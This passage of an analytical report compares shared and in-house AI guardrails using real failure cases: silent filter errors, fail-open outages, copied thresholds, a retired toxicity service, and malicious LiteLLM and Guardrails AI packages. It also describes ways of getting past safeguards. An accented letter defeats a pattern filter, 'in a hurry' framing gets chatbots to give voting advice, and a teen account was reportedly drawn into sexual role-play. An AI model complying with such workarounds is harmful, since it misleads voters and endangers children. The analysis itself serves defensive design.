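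The repairs for Heartbleed and CrowdStrike ensured that the same mistake could not cause the same failure again on a repaired machine. Retraining a guard model on one jailbreak gives no such assurance. The speed of a central fix is a strong reason for sharing in those two cases, but a weaker reason for sharing guardrails.

### Failures that attract less study

These cases are famous because so many people used the components, so, like the CVE counts, they are a poor sample for judging whether sharing is dangerous. Suppose one flaw in a shared library exposes a million people, while a thousand companies each have a different flaw in their own software that exposes a thousand people. The total number of people exposed is the same, but researchers are likely to study the library flaw for years and hear about only a few of the others.

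Case histories also leave out the failures that sharing prevented. Nobody can list the companies that would have written their own encryption if OpenSSL had not existed, or count the customers whose data they would have lost. Case histories are better evidence of how a failure spreads and what slows its repair than of how often shared and private components fail.

A company can fix even a serious failure in its in-house software without outsiders learning of it. Juniper found the intruders' changes in an internal code review three years after they were made, and had to tell its customers because they needed to install a new version. A company that found the same changes in software only it used would have had much less reason to announce them.

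## How guardrails have failed in use

Nobody keeps a list of guardrail failures as complete as the CVE catalogue of software flaws. Public knowledge of these failures comes mostly from vendors' documentation, developers' complaints, journalists' tests and a few security notices. These sources are enough to distinguish several causes and to ask in each case whether a different choice between shared and in-house components would have helped.

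### Checks that fail without an error message

If the hospital's programmers forgot that gpt-oss-safeguard needs OpenAI's message format, they might not notice that its verdicts were unreliable, because a language model usually produces some answer whatever the format. They could make the same kind of mistake with a guard model trained in-house, but they could at least ask the colleagues who had trained it.

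A filter can also check less of a text than its users think. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that it scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A long comment that opened politely and ended with a threat could therefore receive a score based only on the opening.

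Monitoring can fail just as silently. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library can send figures about its activity to a monitoring system. According to NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide, if a programmer turns these figures on but forgets to connect the part that collects them, the library discards them without warning. If the configuration doesn't suit the one engine that produces the figures, the library silently switches to another engine that produces none. Setting `require_iorails=True` prevents this second failure by raising an error and stopping the program from starting. Green and Smith wanted cryptography libraries to produce visible errors like this, but here the programmer has to turn the error on. The setting affects only the monitoring figures, not what the library blocks, but a hospital could easily mistake an empty dashboard for a month with little activity.

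### When the filter is down

If a hosted filter stops responding, the deployer's system must either stop too or continue without the check. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, let requests through unfiltered if the filter was down or too slow, according to the company's *Content filtering* as it stood in October 2024. The response had the usual success code, and only an error message inside it showed that the filter had not run.

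Suppose the hospital's filter is down 0.1 percent of the time, or about 43 minutes a month. If messages still go through during outages, about 100 of the hospital's 100,000 monthly messages would go unchecked. With one harmful message in 2,000, a harmful message would get through this way about once every 20 months. If the hospital instead blocked everything during outages, it would turn away about 100 harmless messages a month, as many as the filter wrongly stops at the higher threshold in the hospital's first example.

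Letting messages through therefore looks better when nobody is trying to get past the filter. But an attacker who notices the outage can send all his requests during those 43 minutes, to every deployer that uses the same service. The hospital could instead pass unchecked messages to a nurse, who would have about 100 more to read each month. An in-house filter can also go down, but its outages would affect only one deployer.

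The right way to handle errors may differ between patients' messages and the chatbot's replies. The software company WSO2 sells a gateway, a program that passes requests between a deployer's software and outside models. The gateway lets deployers set error handling separately for messages and replies.

### Thresholds copied from examples

A programmer may first see a threshold in sample code. In September 2026, Rob Geada of the software company Red Hat published a tutorial on testing guardrails that sets a classifier's threshold to 0.5 without explaining why. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but a hospital that copied the code would be using a threshold that nobody had chosen for its patients.

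No survey shows how many deployers do this, but a review of research involving Perspective offers some evidence. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They describe researchers picking cut-offs such as 0.7 ad hoc and often not reporting them.

Those scores are easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Even if a score *s* is exactly the probability that a text in that collection is toxic, the odds are different where a share *p* of texts is toxic:

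odds of being toxic = *s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *s* = 0.7 and *p* = 1/2,000, the odds are about 0.0012, so about one in 860 messages with that score would be toxic. A message would need a score of 0.9995 to have an even chance of being toxic. A vendor cannot solve this for all deployers, because *p* varies between them. An in-house model trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples has the same problem.

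### Voting information and missing safeguards

Sometimes a company has a safeguard but does not pass it on to its customers, which may have affected a test before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports the results for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Researchers asked seven chatbots and AI search tools common questions from Google's search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

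McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the problem for NPR the day before the election. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the nonprofit had done part of its research through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. The nonprofit made that comparison internally, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

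Anthropic's explanation is plausible. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta told Proof News that the election safeguards on their chatbots did not apply to their APIs. In Anthropic's tests, two earlier Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time when asked about the midterms. But a search doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and a chatbot that another company builds on Claude may have no search tool.

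If Anthropic is right about the cause, a county election office or hospital that builds a chatbot through the API would, like the researchers, lack the safeguards Anthropic uses on its own site. More sharing would have helped here, because Anthropic could offer those safeguards to API customers. The election office could also answer questions about deadlines directly from its own calendar, without using the language model, which no vendor can do as well.

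### A service that closes

Perspective started in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw says there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and it will not directly help users move to another one.

It does point out that others have built tools inspired by Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues examined the main candidates and found that each falls short:

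| Replacement | Problem |
|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open classifier | Trained on Jigsaw's data, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity; covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free, but fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind its default name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | The deployer can supply the definition of harm, but then has to write it well and keep track of changes |

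They judge these tools mainly as research instruments. A newspaper that only wants to hold back abusive comments may find one good enough, but it will have to choose its thresholds again and test the new filter on its own readers' comments.

Every remaining user loses Perspective on the same day, though Jigsaw gave them at least ten months' notice. A newspaper that ran its own copy of an open classifier could keep using it in January. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models, which would give its users the same option, and have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts so that people can compare replacements with it later.

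### Services that change

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes or letting users stay on an old version. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. The new scores may have been better, but a website that kept the same threshold could have flagged only about half as much similar text as before.

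Deployers often can't tell whether a filter has changed. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), a developer at LG Electronics asked why Azure's filter had stopped blocking certain messages. The filter had rated a request for news about Yemen, and even one for the latest technology news, as highly violent, but now rated them as low risk, although LG had not changed its settings. The developer could not tell whether the filter had become more accurate or just weaker, though the new ratings look like an improvement. Microsoft supplied settings that blocked the messages again, but did not say in its summary of the case whether the filter had changed.

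Even asking for a dated version of a model does not always prevent changes. In May 2025 Google updated a preview of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reported that the update seemed to make developers' safety settings useless, so apps for survivors of sexual violence stopped working properly. One developer wrote in *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* that the model refused to talk to survivors even with every filter turned off. Another developer replied that Google had redirected requests for the dated March version to the new model without warning. Google's terms for previews may have allowed this, which is a good reason not to build a service for vulnerable people on a preview.

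A shared filter can also be unsuitable for a whole industry without changing. *Azure OpenAI content_filter 400 errors blocking safe vaccine misinformation correction* (Rota, 2026) describes an assistant that answered patients' questions about vaccines from government sources. Azure's filter allowed "Are vaccines safe?", but when a patient had heard that vaccines cause autism and asked if it was true, the filter blocked the question before the model could correct the rumour. Rota saw the same error in several health-care chatbots.

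A volunteer on Microsoft's forum suggested rewriting such questions in neutral clinical language before they reach the filter. This may work, but it could also hide the wording the filter uses to detect harmful messages. Adding an in-house filter would not have helped, because Azure's would still have blocked the question. The hospital would need a vendor that adjusts its filter for health care or a model without that filter.

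### Malicious versions of trusted packages

Many deployers send their requests to models and filters through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it, built to steal passwords and cloud service keys, on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Two months later an attacker targeted Guardrails AI, a library for adding safety checks to AI applications, in a similar way. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the second attack as *CVE-2026-45758*.

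| | LiteLLM | Guardrails AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 0.10.1 |
| Published | 24 March 2026 | 11 May 2026 |
| Discovery | About an hour after release | Within about two hours |
| Safe versions | 1.82.6 and earlier, or 1.83.0, released six days later | 0.10.0 or 0.10.2 |

Accounts differ on how long people could download the compromised LiteLLM versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. The security company Integrity360 puts the block almost three hours after the first release. The longer time fits the other evidence better. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. By Integrity360's timeline, FutureSearch discovered the attack 69 minutes after the first release.

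The attack could reach companies that had never chosen LiteLLM, because other packages, including some for building AI agents, install it automatically. It did not reach people who used LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image, which specifies the exact version of each package it needs. Anyone who had run a bad version had to install a clean one and, as with Heartbleed, replace every password and key on that machine.

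The maintainers of Guardrails AI said they saw no sign that the malicious version had contacted their systems or that user data had left through them, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45758*. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker would more likely send stolen data somewhere else.

A hospital that wrote its own gateway would have avoided the LiteLLM attack, but its programmers would still have installed other people's packages, which attackers can also target. Specifying exact versions and waiting a day before installing new ones would have been cheaper and would have avoided both attacks. But waiting also delays urgent fixes, as it does for CrowdStrike's customers, and somebody still has to examine new versions early. According to Integrity360, FutureSearch found the LiteLLM attack because the attackers' mistake crashed its system.

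### Filters and rules that companies wrote themselves

Geada's tutorial for Red Hat shows how an in-house filter can go wrong. He first wrote a filter that blocked one well-known attack phrase, and got past it by adding an accent to a single letter. He then wrote a list of more than 30 patterns and compared it with a small classifier that anyone can download. Each entry shows how many prompts the filter handled correctly:

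| Prompts | List of patterns | Downloaded classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ordinary questions | 2 | 2 |
| 3 obvious attacks | 3 | 3 |
| 4 subtler attacks | 0 | 3 |
| 4 harmless questions that resemble attacks | 0 | 4 |

The list blocked someone who wanted to put a laptop into recovery mode. Geada picked the prompts to expose the weaknesses of such lists, so the test can't measure how often they fail. Dedicated classifiers of this kind also raised many false alarms in larger benchmarks. But the list would have looked perfect to an engineer who tested only the first five prompts, which is the mistake Schneier warned about.

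Large companies' own rules can also fail. NPR posed as three different voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five refused at first. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying that the voter was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter. Gemini refused every time. Bot Mutiny reports that the voting study's researchers call such answers "leaky refusals".

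In NPR's test, the same gentle pressure got past safeguards that four companies had built separately. The test was small and covered one kind of request, and OpenAI objected that it deliberately sought a particular response. Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to the criteria in NPR's prompts, and that only about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude ask for voting advice. With a shared set of follow-up questions, all four companies could have found the problem before the election, and each could have fixed its own chatbot.

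AI Incident Database's *Incident 1157* describes a journalist who opened a Gemini account for an invented 13-year-old in spring 2025 and reportedly got the chatbot to produce sexual role-play, despite Google's extra protections for teenagers. A shared filter might have caught this, but only if it had treated the user as a child, and Google would have had to give it the age on the account.

### What better incident reports would settle

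The database's summary of that incident does not identify the filter that failed or estimate how many teenagers could have had the same experience. Security notices are more precise, but they can contain mistakes. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* includes a second notice about Guardrails AI that attributes the problem to an account on a different package store and discusses charting software. The text may have been copied from a notice about another incident.

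Publicly known guardrail failures are a biased sample, as they are in cryptography. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that the lack of similar evidence about closed competitors does not show that they are better.

A useful report of a failure would include the component and its version, the threshold, whether the filter was running at the time, how many people were affected, and how long the repair took. Researchers could then separate a guard model's misses from mistakes in connecting it, which need different remedies.

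Comparing failure rates also requires knowing how many deployers use each kind of filter. Suppose 900 deployers use shared filters and 100 use their own, and that of 100 reported failures, 60 involve shared filters and 40 involve in-house ones. Shared filters account for more of the failures, but their rate is about 7 per 100 deployers, compared with 40 per 100 for in-house filters. The comparison is fair only if both groups report their failures equally often, which is unlikely.
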